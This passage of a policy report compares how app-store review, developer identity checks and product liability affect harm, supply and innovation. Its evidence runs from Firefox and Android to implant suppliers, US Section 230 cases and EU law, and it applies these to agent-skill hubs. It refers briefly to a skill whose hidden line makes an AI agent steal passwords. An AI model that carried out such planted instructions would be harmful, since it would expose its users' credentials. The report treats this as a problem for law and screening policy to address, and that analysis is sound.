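Nobody counted deepfakes before and after Civitai banned models of real people, so researchers learned little about harm from the ban. Researchers learn the most from a rule change when someone keeps the same records before and after it and also tracks a similar market whose rules stayed the same. They can then subtract the change in the unaffected market, a method economists call difference-in-differences. ClawHub has figures from before and after it began scanning, but there is no such market to compare them with, and the same is true of most changes in screening. There are better studies of changes in liability, mostly for medical devices.

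### Firefox add-ons: from review before release to review after

In September 2017 Mozilla stopped requiring human review before publishing most new add-ons (extensions) for its Firefox browser. *Extension review wait times are about to get much shorter* (Mozilla, 2017) explains that Mozilla's add-on store would publish add-ons written in the newer WebExtensions format shortly after upload. Human reviewers would look at them later, starting with those whose code and other data suggested the most risk. Previously, Mozilla approved or rejected every add-on submitted for listing in the store.

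Under the old rule, a minority of publishers waited a long time for review. In one month early in 2017, Mozilla reviewed 1,412 submissions, 72% of them in fewer than five days and 24% after more than ten, which implies an average wait of at least 2.6 days. In a later month, still before the rule changed, it reviewed 83% in fewer than five days and 15% after more than ten, which implies an average of at least 1.6 days. A Mozilla employee answering questions below the announcement said approval took less than a day under the new rule.

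The new rule also created a delay between when an add-on enters the store and when anyone examines it. That delay matters more to users than the publishers' wait, but Mozilla gave no figures for it. Mozilla stopped publishing its queue statistics that autumn because publishers no longer had to wait long.

Mozilla's planning page *Add-ons/QA/Testplan/Reviewer Tools Updates* calls the security implications of the change "significant" and notes that the reviewers had trained on the old system. Within weeks of the change, users reported that automatically approved add-ons were using people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Mozilla disabled the add-ons, but the same employee said the company had no clear policy on mining because the practice was new to Firefox, so a reviewer checking the add-ons before release might also have approved them.

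Even a full count of bad add-ons would have been hard to interpret, because the new format could have reduced malware while the later review increased it. Mozilla introduced the format partly because it limits the damage an add-on can do, and from November 2017 Firefox accepted only that format. The effect on supply is just as unclear. Submissions had been growing for months before the change, partly because developers were adapting their Chrome extensions for Firefox.

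Mozilla later reversed the policy for some add-ons. In a support thread, *AMO review changes to high impact extensions*, a publisher quotes the company's notice that a person must again approve any extension with a very large number of users before release. The rule requires expensive review where a mistake would hurt the most people. It also covers an attacker who buys a popular extension and changes it, which a check on new publishers would miss. It does not cover malicious add-ons that still have few users.

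Reviewers also need code they can read. Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* requires publishers who submit compressed or machine-generated code to supply the original source and instructions for rebuilding the add-on from it. A hub that wanted people to review popular local tool servers would need a similar rule.

### Apple's check and Google's open door

For several years Apple and Google had different rules for their app stores. Apple examined every app and update before release, while Google let developers publish with a click. Comino, Manenti and Mariuzzo (2018), in *Updates Management in Mobile Applications*, studied the 1,000 most downloaded apps in each store in five European countries between September 2013 and February 2014. On average, developers updated their apps every 13 days on Google Play and every 58 days in Apple's store.

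Comino and colleagues explain the gap with a model of a developer whose app is losing popularity. The developer has reason to release any update that might get people talking, even one that improves nothing, because an app with few downloads has little to lose if users dislike the update. Apple's check blocks such updates, so the average update should be better, and win more downloads, in Apple's store than on Google Play.

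The estimates fit this account. An update raised download growth by 26% in Apple's store and had little effect on Google Play. Developers in Apple's store were also more likely to update after their downloads had fallen, while past performance did not affect the likelihood of an update on Google Play.

Better developers may have preferred Apple, so Comino and colleagues repeated the analysis with apps that appeared in both stores. The difference shrank, and they attribute what remained to Apple's check. Android also runs on many more kinds of device, which may require more frequent updates whatever the store's rules. The study's main estimates cover only apps that stayed among the most popular for at least four months in a row. The download figures were a data company's estimates, which were off by about 25% on average in the company's own test.

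Comino and colleagues did not measure theft or privacy violations. Since they looked only at successful apps, they also could not count the apps that developers never wrote because Apple might reject them.

The update figures still matter to a hub considering whether to review every new version, because a publisher who updates every 13 days would create about 28 reviews a year, compared with about six for one who updates every 58 days. If review discourages trivial updates, the hub will have fewer versions to check, but it may also discourage small security repairs.

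A store can also raise its standards without excluding anyone, by making a quality badge harder to earn. In *Certification, Reputation, and Entry*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues studied such a change in eBay's own records and found that more new sellers entered. One plausible reason is that a newcomer without a badge looks less suspicious when fewer established sellers have one.

What the badge measures also matters. In 2016 eBay dropped most buyers' reports from its badge criteria and added measures of what sellers do, such as how fast they ship. *Designing Quality Certificates* explains that buyers' reports are closer to what customers care about but depend partly on luck, which may discourage sellers' effort. Such reports would be even less useful in a skill store, since users rated malicious Chrome extensions about as highly as harmless ones. A badge for publishers who sign their releases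 and repair flaws quickly would be harder to earn by deceiving users.

### Naming Android developers

Google is now testing developer identity checks on a large scale. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, reported that since 30 September, certified Android devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have accepted apps from participating stores only if the developers have verified their identities. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, reported that Google will extend the rules to the rest of the world in January 2027.

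According to Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rules, developers who register must pay a fee, show government identification, prove that they hold the private key that signs their apps, and list the identifiers of all their present and future apps. The campaign overstates the effect when it says creators will no longer be able to share an app with friends without Google's approval. A user can still install an unregistered app after several extra steps and a 24-hour wait. The wait alone may stop some fraud, since a swindler who talks a victim through an installation by phone would have to keep the victim persuaded for a day.

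Identity checks make liability more effective by making lawsuits more likely. In Shavell's example, a publisher who could do $55,000 of harm but owns $1,000 spends nothing on care if the chance of a lawsuit is 1%. If registration raised that chance to 20%, an invented figure, he would expect to pay $200 after an accident and would spend $29.96 on care. That leaves a 5% chance of an accident and $2,750 of expected harm. A publisher who could pay for all the harm would raise spending on care from $40.07 to $70.03, which leaves $50 of expected harm. The poorer publisher's expected harm is still 55 times as high because he owns one fifty-fifth of what he would owe.

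Even a 20% chance may be optimistic. Google holds the records, so a victim would probably need its cooperation or a court order to learn the developer's name, and would then have to sue someone who might live abroad. Criminals can also register with borrowed or stolen identity documents, or take over an honest developer's account, as the npm attackers did.

Registration may therefore help more with removal than with liability, because a banned developer would need a new identity, not just a new email address, to try again.

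The staggered start suits a difference-in-differences study. From October to December 2026, the new rules apply only in the four countries, so Google could compare how the amount of malware phones encounter changes there and elsewhere. Three months is short, and attackers who prepare for the worldwide deadline may change their methods everywhere at once. Outsiders can make the comparison only if they can get malware rates by country.

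### Five cents of plastic

Medical implants provide the best evidence on how lawsuits affect parts suppliers. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Surgeons discovered that the joints were breaking up, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the joints and had plenty of money. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost the company more than $40 million. Each joint contained five cents' worth of DuPont's polymer, and the company's total revenue from the joints was a few thousand dollars.

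*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo 2019, final version 2022) describes what happened next. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, as did Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In a survey in the early 1990s, about 60% of suppliers said they would not supply implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as the main reason. Suppliers lost little by leaving, because implants brought in about 0.005% as much revenue as their other markets. Many of the remaining suppliers demanded that implant makers cover their legal costs and prove that they had the insurance or assets to do so.

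Galasso and Luo measured the effect on new products by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because patients' fears or lawsuits against the makers might have reduced patenting by themselves. Patenting in the two groups moved together until 1990. After that, patenting of implants fell by 36% relative to other devices, and the gap was still growing in 1995.

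Several checks suggest that the loss of suppliers was a large part of the cause. American firms cut their implant patents more than foreign firms, which could buy from foreign suppliers but faced the same American courts when they sold in the United States. Applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices in the United States, also fell. Surgeons did not carry out fewer implant procedures relative to other procedures. Patenting of the polymers themselves did not fall, because the suppliers still had all their other customers.

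Galasso and Luo use a small model to explain why a supplier might leave instead of raising its price. Measure prices so that the most any implant maker would pay for a unit of material is 1. At price p, a share 1 − p of implant makers buy. If each unit sold to them brings an expected legal cost of l, the supplier's profit from them is

(p − l)(1 − p)

This is largest when p = (1 + l)/2. As the legal cost rises, the supplier charges more and fewer implant makers buy. Once l reaches 1, no implant maker would pay enough to cover the legal cost, and the supplier serves only its other customers.

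The same model explains why legal costs can easily stop people from publishing free components. A publisher who charges nothing (p = 0) cannot pass on the legal cost l of each download. If publishing brings a benefit of b per download, such as reputation or job offers, the publisher stops once l exceeds b. For a hobbyist with no assets, l is close to zero, but for a company with billions of dollars it could quickly exceed b.

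### The 1998 law that shielded suppliers

Congress found that suppliers of implant materials were leaving the market, partly because of the cost of litigation, even though courts had "very rarely" held them liable. The *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* gave suppliers a quick way to have lawsuits over implants dismissed. A supplier generally remains liable only if it made the implant, sold the implant, or delivered material that did not meet the contract or specifications. If a related company made the implant and can't pay, a court may treat the supplier as the manufacturer. This keeps a rich company from making risky implants through a poor subsidiary.

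Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement in supply a year after the law passed. Galasso and Luo found that implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to other devices four or five years after the law but did not rise above it. They conclude that the missing inventions were lost rather than delayed. They treat the recovery as only suggestive evidence of the law's effect, because by then implant makers had also found other suppliers and offered better contracts.

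Nobody has weighed the lost implants against the injuries that the suppliers' withdrawal may have prevented. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but that figure does not fully account for any benefit from avoiding devices that would have failed inside patients.

### Where the likeness to AI components ends

The developer of a large open model is in a similar position to DuPont. It has money, earns little or nothing from each copy, and cannot track what thousands of small firms build with its product. If one of those firms harms somebody and goes bankrupt, the developer is the obvious party to sue. The implant evidence suggests that such a developer might stop releasing models even if it expected to win every case.

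When DuPont stopped selling, implant makers ran short of material, but when a developer stops publishing AI models, existing copies stay in use. Liability would therefore mainly reduce the supply of newer models, and users would keep the old ones, with any flaws that the developer no longer has a reason to repair.

An agent skill is more like a finished artificial jaw joint than the polymer used to make one. Its publisher knows its purpose and decides how it works, so the argument that suppliers can't foresee how others will use their materials is weak here. If the publisher of an expense-report skill stops offering it, another can write a similar one, but implant makers told Congress that finding a replacement material was extremely expensive.

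DuPont's polymer also had many harmless uses and nothing hidden in it, whereas a model file that steals passwords when a program loads it is harmful in itself. Under the 1998 law, the test for bad materials is whether they met the buyer's contract or specifications, but people who download a free component rarely have either. A similar shield for AI components would need another test, such as whether the component did something its description did not disclose.

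### Lawsuits against the makers themselves

A company that designs a whole product can respond to a lawsuit by making the product safer. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020 and recorded which faced large groups of related lawsuits. During the lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, the defendants were about 40% less likely to apply for FDA approval of a new device in the same category. Competitors' applications in that category also fell, but by less.

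Firms kept introducing devices in other categories, even closely related ones, and their patenting did not slow. New product introductions in the affected categories recovered soon after the lawsuits ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were less likely to be associated with deaths and injuries, and firms filed more patents related to safety. Injury reports are an imperfect measure because publicity can change what doctors report, but the increase in safety patents is also consistent with safer devices.

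The law may lengthen the seven-year wait for a safer device. Galasso and Luo note that a redesign can help a patient's lawyers argue that the original was defective, so lawyers advise firms to be careful about changing a product during a lawsuit. A publisher facing a similar suit might hesitate to repair a faulty tool server. A rule that kept repairs out of evidence would let the publisher fix it at once.

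The same study examines a natural experiment in which the FDA, between 1999 and 2019, put reports of problems with some 100 categories of device into a database that it did not disclose to the public. Whether the public could see such reports substantially affected the likelihood of lawsuits. Hubs hold comparable records when users report harmful components. Publishing them would help victims discover that others had suffered the same loss, making lawsuits more likely without any change in the law.

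Safety rules and liability came closest to direct conflict in 2008, when the US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review were protected from lawsuits under state law. Lawsuits over these devices then fell, and Galasso and Luo used the drop to confirm that litigation holds back new products. The exemption covers only the devices the FDA examines most closely, which fits Schwartzstein and Shleifer's view that approval should replace lawsuits only when the regulator judges better than a court.

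### Harm, supply and new products compared

| Rule or event | Harm | Supply | New products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox add-ons reviewed after release, 2017 | Reports of coin miners; no count | Approval in under a day; submissions already rising | Not measured |
| Apple's check compared with Google's, 2013–14 | Not measured | Not measured | Fewer updates, with more effect on downloads |
| Lawsuits against suppliers of implant materials, from 1990 | Not measured | About 60% of surveyed suppliers unwilling to sell | Implant patents down 36% |
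| Shield for those suppliers, 1998 | Not measured | Modest improvement in the first year | Patents recovered in four or five years |
| Lawsuits against device makers, 1995–2020 | Newer devices safer | Competitors also slowed | Applications about 40% less likely during lawsuits |

These studies provide little evidence about harm, and the only firm finding comes from liability. That finding concerns large companies that could pay, stayed in business and knew their products well, so it supports lawsuits against companies that publish tool servers but gives little reason to expect that liability would deter anonymous thieves. The evidence on supply and new products is a reason not to sue the richest party when it had little control over the harm. None of the screening studies shows that review before release reduces harm, mainly because the stores didn't publish counts of bad uploads from both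 before and after they changed their rules.

A hub could fill that gap cheaply. ClawHub grew by roughly 53,000 skills between March and the end of May 2026. Suppose it ran 20,000 new skills through its usual scans, released half as it does now, and had a person check the other half first. If 0.3% of the skills that pass the scans were malicious, about 30 would reach users from the unchecked half. If reviewers caught half of the malicious skills they checked, about 15 would reach users from the checked half, a difference that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. The hub would also learn how many harmless skills the reviewers rejected, which none of these studies measured.

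## What the law lets victims recover, and from whom

In Shavell's model, how much liability deters a party depends on its chance of being sued and the share of the harm it can pay for. Earlier examples assumed that an anonymous publisher had a 1% chance of being sued and $1,000 in assets. Statutes, rulings and enforcement figures allow rough estimates in place of these guesses for publishers, hubs and the firms that build components into products.

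### Finding and suing a publisher

Third Way, an American think tank, estimated in 2018 that about three in 1,000 cyber incidents recorded by the FBI led to an arrest. Allowing for unreported crimes, it put the rate closer to one in 2,000. The estimate is old and covers every kind of cybercrime, but it suggests that 1% was, if anything, too high. At an arrest rate of 0.3%, a punishment deters a $500 theft only if the thief thinks it at least as bad as losing about $167,000. A prison sentence may be enough to deter someone who lives where the police will act. A thief who robs hundreds of people also gives investigators many chances to catch him, so his overall risk of arrest is higher than the rate per incident.

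A victim who wants money has to name a defendant and deliver the court papers. The California Court of Appeal's *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020) shows how hard that can be. Angela Bolger bought a laptop battery on Amazon for $12.30 from "E-Life", a name that a company called Lenoge Technology (HK) used there. The battery exploded and put her in hospital for two weeks. Lenoge received her lawsuit but never appeared in court, and another company she sued never appeared either. She learned that delivering the papers to a third, in China, could take two to three years. The publisher of a free skill leaves far fewer records than these registered companies, which had shipped goods and taken money.

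Victims may be unable to recover from a defendant abroad, even a rich and famous one. Tran gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim raised questions about which country's courts would hear it and whose law would apply, and it never went ahead.

Large companies have more success suing foreign defendants. In 2024, Google sued two people in China and Hong Kong, accusing them of uploading 87 fake investment apps to Google Play. Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing* reports that in June 2026 a New York judge barred an alleged Chinese cybercrime operation from using Google's Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams. Such an order may help Google disrupt the group, but it does not compensate victims.

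A licence disclaimer may protect an honest but careless publisher whom victims can find, but it does little for a thief they can't find. ClawHub's MIT-0 licence disclaims all warranties and liability. In *Diep v. Apple, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, explained that courts generally enforce such terms against claims for breach of warranty, breach of contract and negligence, but that California and Maryland limit their use to excuse a party's own fraud.

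The accounting firm's clients never accepted the licence, so it probably doesn't bind them. They could sue the publisher for negligence, but they would have to prove that he owed them a duty of care and that a careful person would have caught the flaw. Few lawyers would take that case against a hobbyist with modest savings.

AI agents complicate matters further because the agent carries out the harmful act. Techdirt reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Techdirt adds that the hard part is working out which person. For the receipt skill, the obvious candidate is the author of the hidden line, but the agent ran on someone else's machine with that user's permissions.

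### Why American hubs rarely pay for what they host

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 provides that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else supplied. In Diep v. Apple, a court applied this rule to a malicious app. Two people sued Apple for letting Toast Plus, an imitation of a cryptocurrency app, into the App Store. One claimed to have lost about $5,000 and the other about $500,000 (Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Does More Ninth Circuit Things in its Latest Section 230*).

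The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of seven of the plaintiffs' ten claims, including negligence. It treated the app as information from another party, and authorising, monitoring and failing to remove it as publishing decisions, which Section 230 protects. The ruling does not bind later courts, but it closely follows the circuit's older cases.

By that reasoning, a hub has the same protection whether it examines uploads well or badly. For hosting, American hubs are close to the one in Hua and Spier's example that bears no liability and audits nobody. They do whatever screening they do for reasons other than avoiding liability.

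### Suing over what the hub promised

Three of the claims in Diep survived because they concerned Apple's own statements about the App Store and its review process. Section 230 does not cover what a company itself says, and Apple's terms of use could not excuse its own false or misleading statements. The Ninth Circuit still found the complaint too vague and sent those claims back so the plaintiffs could explain which statements would mislead a reasonable consumer and how they had relied on them.

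Other victims have since built their cases on Apple's marketing. CoinGeek's *App store contains crypto scams, lawsuit against Apple claims* reports a suit by Danyell Shin, who sent $80,000 to a fake exchange called Swiftcrypt. In *Kapil v. Apple, Inc* (Northern District of California, 2025), one plaintiff had lost $1,236,000 through an app called Digicoins. The judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown which statements they had read before downloading the apps, but she allowed them to try again. She also rejected their demand for restitution as pleaded, because restitution returns only money that the defendant acquired, and the thieves, not Apple, had the money.

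Google has fared even better. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California federal judge dismissed a suit accusing Google of falsely advertising Google Play as safe, finding that Section 230 barred the claims. The ruling is hard to reconcile with Diep, which allowed claims about a store's own statements to proceed. The judge let these plaintiffs amend their complaint too.

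A lawsuit filed in July 2026 may test the argument better. MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Lawsuit Over Fake Bitcoin Wallet Scam in App Store* (2026) describes three people who say they lost a total of about $1.8 million in 2025 to a fake version of Sparrow Wallet, a Bitcoin program that has no iPhone version. Sparrow's developer, Craig Raw, complained publicly in January 2024 that a fake app was still in the store weeks after he and others reported it. Apple says it acted swiftly to remove the imitations. Under Diep, a slow removal is a publishing decision, so the earlier warnings mainly help the plaintiffs show that Apple's assurances were false.

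Raw also uploaded a placeholder app to warn iPhone users that Sparrow runs only on desktop computers. Apple's screening, which had let imitations of Sparrow through, wrongly flagged his developer account for termination over "dishonest activity." Apple later reversed the decision.

Under these cases, a hub does not become liable by checking uploads, but it may by advertising the checks, which gives it an odd incentive not to mention them. The MCP Registry's warning to expect almost no moderation is about as legally safe a statement as a hub can make, while a company that invites people to trust its store gives them something to sue over. The accounting firm's clients could not sue on this basis anyway, because they never visited ClawHub and so did not rely on anything it said.

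### Batteries and apps

American courts have been much more willing to hold online stores responsible for physical goods. In the Fourth Circuit's *Erie Insurance Company v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2019), a headlamp bought on Amazon from a seller called Dream Light set fire to a house, causing $313,166.57 in damage. The court held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon, because the insurer was suing over a defective product and not over anything Amazon had published.

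Amazon won on another ground. Maryland makes the "seller" of a defective product liable, and the court read "seller" to mean someone who owns the product and transfers ownership for a price. Amazon had stored, packed and shipped the headlamp and collected the money, but Dream Light owned it until the customer bought it. The judges compared Amazon's role to that of UPS, which delivered the parcel.

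The California Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in Bolger's case and held Amazon strictly liable. Amazon had kept $4.87 of the $12.30 Bolger paid. The judges reasoned that Amazon was sometimes the only company in the chain that an injured buyer could reach, that it could press sellers to improve safety, and that it could pass the cost back to them. Amazon's contract already required sellers to cover such claims, and larger sellers had to carry insurance.

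In *Loomis v. Amazon.com LLC* (2021), a case about a hoverboard, the California Court of Appeal extended strict liability to goods Amazon had neither stored nor shipped (Goldman 2021, *California Court Holds Amazon Strictly Liable for Marketplace Items Amazon Didn’t Fulfill*). In a concurring opinion with reasoning much like Shavell's, Justice Wiley describes modern tort law as "a judicial quest to minimize the social costs of accidents" and predicts that Amazon will find ways to prevent accidents once it knows it must pay for them.

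Courts still disagree about whether Amazon is liable for goods it ships for other sellers. In *Berkley Regional Insurance Company v. John Doe Battery Manufacturer* (2026), the Eighth Circuit considered a phone battery marked "Amazon's Choice" that had caught fire in an office and done $3,881,280 of damage. The court found that courts in several states had held Amazon liable for such goods, while the Texas Supreme Court and the Fourth Circuit had not, and it asked Minnesota's highest court to decide for that state. *Platform Liability Is Expanding* (Etemad and Kilger, 2026) describes a different route in Washington, where the state Supreme Court let negligence claims proceed on the allegation that Amazon had promoted sodium nitrite, a chemical that people had used for suicide, despite known risks.

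Insurers brought both the headlamp case and the Minnesota case after paying their customers' losses. Unlike many victims, an insurer has lawyers and enough at stake to sue. If the accounting firm had cyber insurance, its insurer might pursue the contractor or the hub when the firm would not.

A great deal of money for hubs depends on whether the law treats a harmful component like a battery or like an app. The Ninth Circuit called the Toast Plus software information, and an agent skill fits that description even better because it may consist entirely of written sentences. The California court's reasons also apply only partly to hubs. A hub is often the only party a victim can find, and it can refuse to host a publisher who won't improve, but a free hub can't pass its losses on to publishers whose names it doesn't know.

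Bolger's case also shows that removing a seller does not protect people who have already bought its products. Amazon suspended Lenoge after a cluster of safety reports about its batteries and blocked it permanently three weeks later. Bolger's battery exploded less than a month after the permanent block. Amazon already had buyers' email addresses but warned them only after she sued. A hub cannot email a warning to people who downloaded a component without an account.

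### Payments and the cost of winning

A hub's protection may depend on whether it takes money. EPIC's *Section 230 Does Not Immunize App Stores for Selling Illegal Casino Chips* (2026) explains that players of casino-style apps sued Apple, Google and Meta for processing their payments. MLex's *Meta, Google, Apple denied Section 230 immunity in US casino app litigation* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a federal judge rejected the companies' Section 230 defence and let consumer-protection claims under the laws of states other than California proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Shed Bulk of Claims Over Casino App Commissions* (2025) adds that the judge dismissed most of the claims, partly because most states' laws on recovering gambling losses don't apply to the companies.

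Meta (2026) says in its appeal brief that the judge protected the hosting and promotion of the games, but not the handling of purchases inside them. The appeal was still pending in July 2026. If the distinction survives, hubs that sell components will face more risk than hubs that give them away. The extra risk could discourage paid hubs, where liability for publishers works best because payment records help victims find the publisher.

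EPIC, a privacy group, sided with the players. It argues that Section 230 exists so that platforms don't have to choose between removing everything doubtful, removing nothing, and no longer hosting other people's material, and that liability for payments would not force that choice. The worry that liability would make platforms remove too much is sound for free hubs, which lose no fee when they reject a harmless skill.

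A company can also spend a lot on a lawsuit it wins. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in California v. Meta that a company can't appeal at once when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that this will draw large and small services into long lawsuits. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), the court treated Section 230 as a defence to liability, not as a right to avoid a lawsuit altogether. In the headlamp case, the Fourth Circuit had described the law as protection from costly legal battles as well as from liability.

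The jaw-implant lawsuits cost DuPont more than $61,000 each, although it lost none at trial. A volunteer-run hub could not survive many such lawsuits, even if it won them all. The cost also depends little on how well the hub screens, so it gives the hub little incentive to be careful.

### Hosts in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives hosts narrower protection. A host is not liable for illegal material that users upload if it does not know about the material or removes it promptly after finding out. Hosts must offer a way to report illegal content, and a sufficiently precise report counts as knowledge. The Act forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor uploads, and hosts do not lose their protection by checking voluntarily and in good faith.

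The European rule therefore gives hubs a reason to act on reports but little reason to search for malicious components themselves. If a hub covered by the Act had received a precise report of the malicious skill omnicogg and then left it up for two months, as ClawHub did after JFrog's public warning, the hub would probably have lost its protection from liability. A victim would still need a ground for compensation in national law, because losing that protection only removes the hub's defence.

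Online marketplaces must also collect the names, addresses and identity documents of business sellers before letting them trade with consumers, which makes those sellers easier to sue. The duty doesn't cover hobbyists who give skills away, and small marketplaces are exempt, so it leaves out many of the publishers whom victims find hardest to trace.

### Producers under the new European rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does more for victims. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A producer that took all reasonable care must still pay for harm from a defective product, and no contract or licence can remove that duty. AI developers count as producers, and software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it over a network, so the directive covers a company's remote tool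 server.

The maker of a defective component shares liability with the maker of the finished product, and a victim can claim the whole amount from either. The producer still owes full compensation if an outsider exploited the defect, such as a hacker exploiting a security flaw. An honest publisher is therefore liable if his mistake lets an attacker in, provided that he publishes as a business.

Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for the defect, not the volunteer who wrote the software. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so can asking for personal data in return. Most skills on ClawHub are exempt, but a model that a large company gives away to attract paying customers might not be.

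Courts have not settled whether a skill counts as a product under the directive. The preamble says that information is not a product, and gives e-books and the mere source code of software as examples. A skill with scripts looks like software, but one that is just a page of English instructions looks more like a short e-book, even though an agent will carry them out.

The directive also limits claims to individuals, who can claim for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Lost money or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself. If the medical chatbot in Tran's example injured a patient, the case would fit the directive well. The receipt skill case would not, because the firm is a company and its clients lost passwords and perhaps money. The firm and its clients would have to rely on data protection law or ordinary negligence.

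A marketplace can be liable in place of the producer if it presented the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the marketplace, or someone acting under its authority, was supplying it. The victim can then ask it to name a responsible company in the EU, and the marketplace becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month. A hub can avoid this liability by clearly displaying each publisher's name. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims who find nobody able to pay, but does not require them to.

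These claims may be easier to prove than older ones. Courts can order a producer to disclose evidence and presume that a product was defective when its complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Tran reads the reform as an admission that people harmed by AI systems were at a disadvantage in court. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have offered similar help with fault-based claims, including some that the product rules don't cover, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

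### The firm that builds the component in

European law exempts volunteers and mostly spares hubs, so liability falls on the integrator, the business that puts a component into a product. Victims usually know who that is. In the running example, it is the contractor who built the accounting firm's assistant.

The contractor can examine the skill before using it, but everyone else who uses it must examine it too. If 1,000 firms each spend $50 examining the same skill, they spend $50,000 on work that a hub could do once and share. The arrangement gives integrators the right incentive for choices that only they make, such as which accounts the assistant can reach, but it is a wasteful way to find a password line that is the same in every copy.

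The accounting firm could also ask the contractor to promise a fixed payment if the assistant fails. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, calculates that this payment must at least equal the loss divided by the client's chance of proving the failure, the same arithmetic as Schmitz's correction to damages. But courts refuse to enforce a promise that looks like a penalty. Bauer puts the American limit at about the loss itself, and uses a range of 1.2 to four times the loss for England. American contract law therefore rules out most of the correction that Schmitz recommends for courts.

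The contractor's assets also limit what victims can recover. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, reports that exclusions for generative AI began to appear in business insurance in January 2026. In his comparison of six kinds of professional work under four legal systems, the provider's ability to pay was the tighter limit in three of the 24 combinations before the exclusions and in 11 afterwards. He chose the inputs instead of measuring them, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Tran notes that some large insurers are piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors, so a contractor may be able to buy back part of the cover.

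### Duties that apply before release

European law also requires some care in advance. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities to the authorities, sending a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must design products securely, repair flaws throughout a support period and take care when they include other people's components, even free ones. For most products the manufacturer assesses its own compliance, so the authorities usually check only after release.

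The Act does not cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use, such as foundations, have lighter duties and face no fines. Hosting other people's software in an open repository does not by itself bring the host under the Act. The Act will therefore do little to make hubs screen components, but it gives manufacturers a reason to prefer those whose publishers repair them.

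The AI Act requires the supplier of a component used in a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applicants, to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Publishers who release components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Amendments in 2026 delayed most of the high-risk rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

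Bills in the US Congress would change liability more than these European duties do. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers in federal court. It would restrict developers' use of contract terms to escape liability, and foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits. That would have spared Bolger the wait of two to three years, at least against companies that obeyed, but a publisher who uploads malware under an invented name would not appoint an agent.

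Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead shield developers from lawsuits over errors when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, as long as the developers publish information about how the models work. The test for this safe harbour is much easier than the one Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose. Both bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

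### Rough values for each party

The last column of the table is the share of the harm that each party should expect to pay, calculated by multiplying the two columns before it. Only the thief's chance of paying is based on a measured figure, Third Way's arrest rate, and arrests seldom lead to compensation. The other estimates are judgements based on the rulings and rules above, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

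| Party | Chance of having to pay | Share of the harm then paid | Expected share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with an invented name | under 1% | about 2% | under 0.02% |
| Named hobbyist whose free component was faulty | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Company whose component was faulty | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| American hub, for hosting | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| European hub that ignored a precise report | 20% | 100% | 20% |
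| Integrator whom the victims know | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The company's figure is based on a loss that the law recognises. The chance of having to pay may be well above 30% for an injury in Europe and well below 30% for stolen money. The hub's 1% leaves out the cost of defending lawsuits, which careful and careless hubs both bear.

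## The comparison worked through for three components

Whether a hub should screen depends on how many uploads are harmful, how well the check works, how much it burdens honest publishers and how much harm liability already prevents. Some of these figures come from earlier sections. The rest are assumptions, and readers can replace any they doubt and redo the calculation.

### The formula

Suppose a hub screens 100,000 skills from anonymous publishers. ClawHub's automated reviewer judged 206 of 67,453 skills malicious, or 0.3%, so assume that 300 of the 100,000 are harmful. Assume also that each review costs $1, that delay costs the publisher and users of each harmless skill $5, and that wrongly blocking a harmless skill costs them $200. Finally, assume that the review catches 80% of harmful skills and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones.

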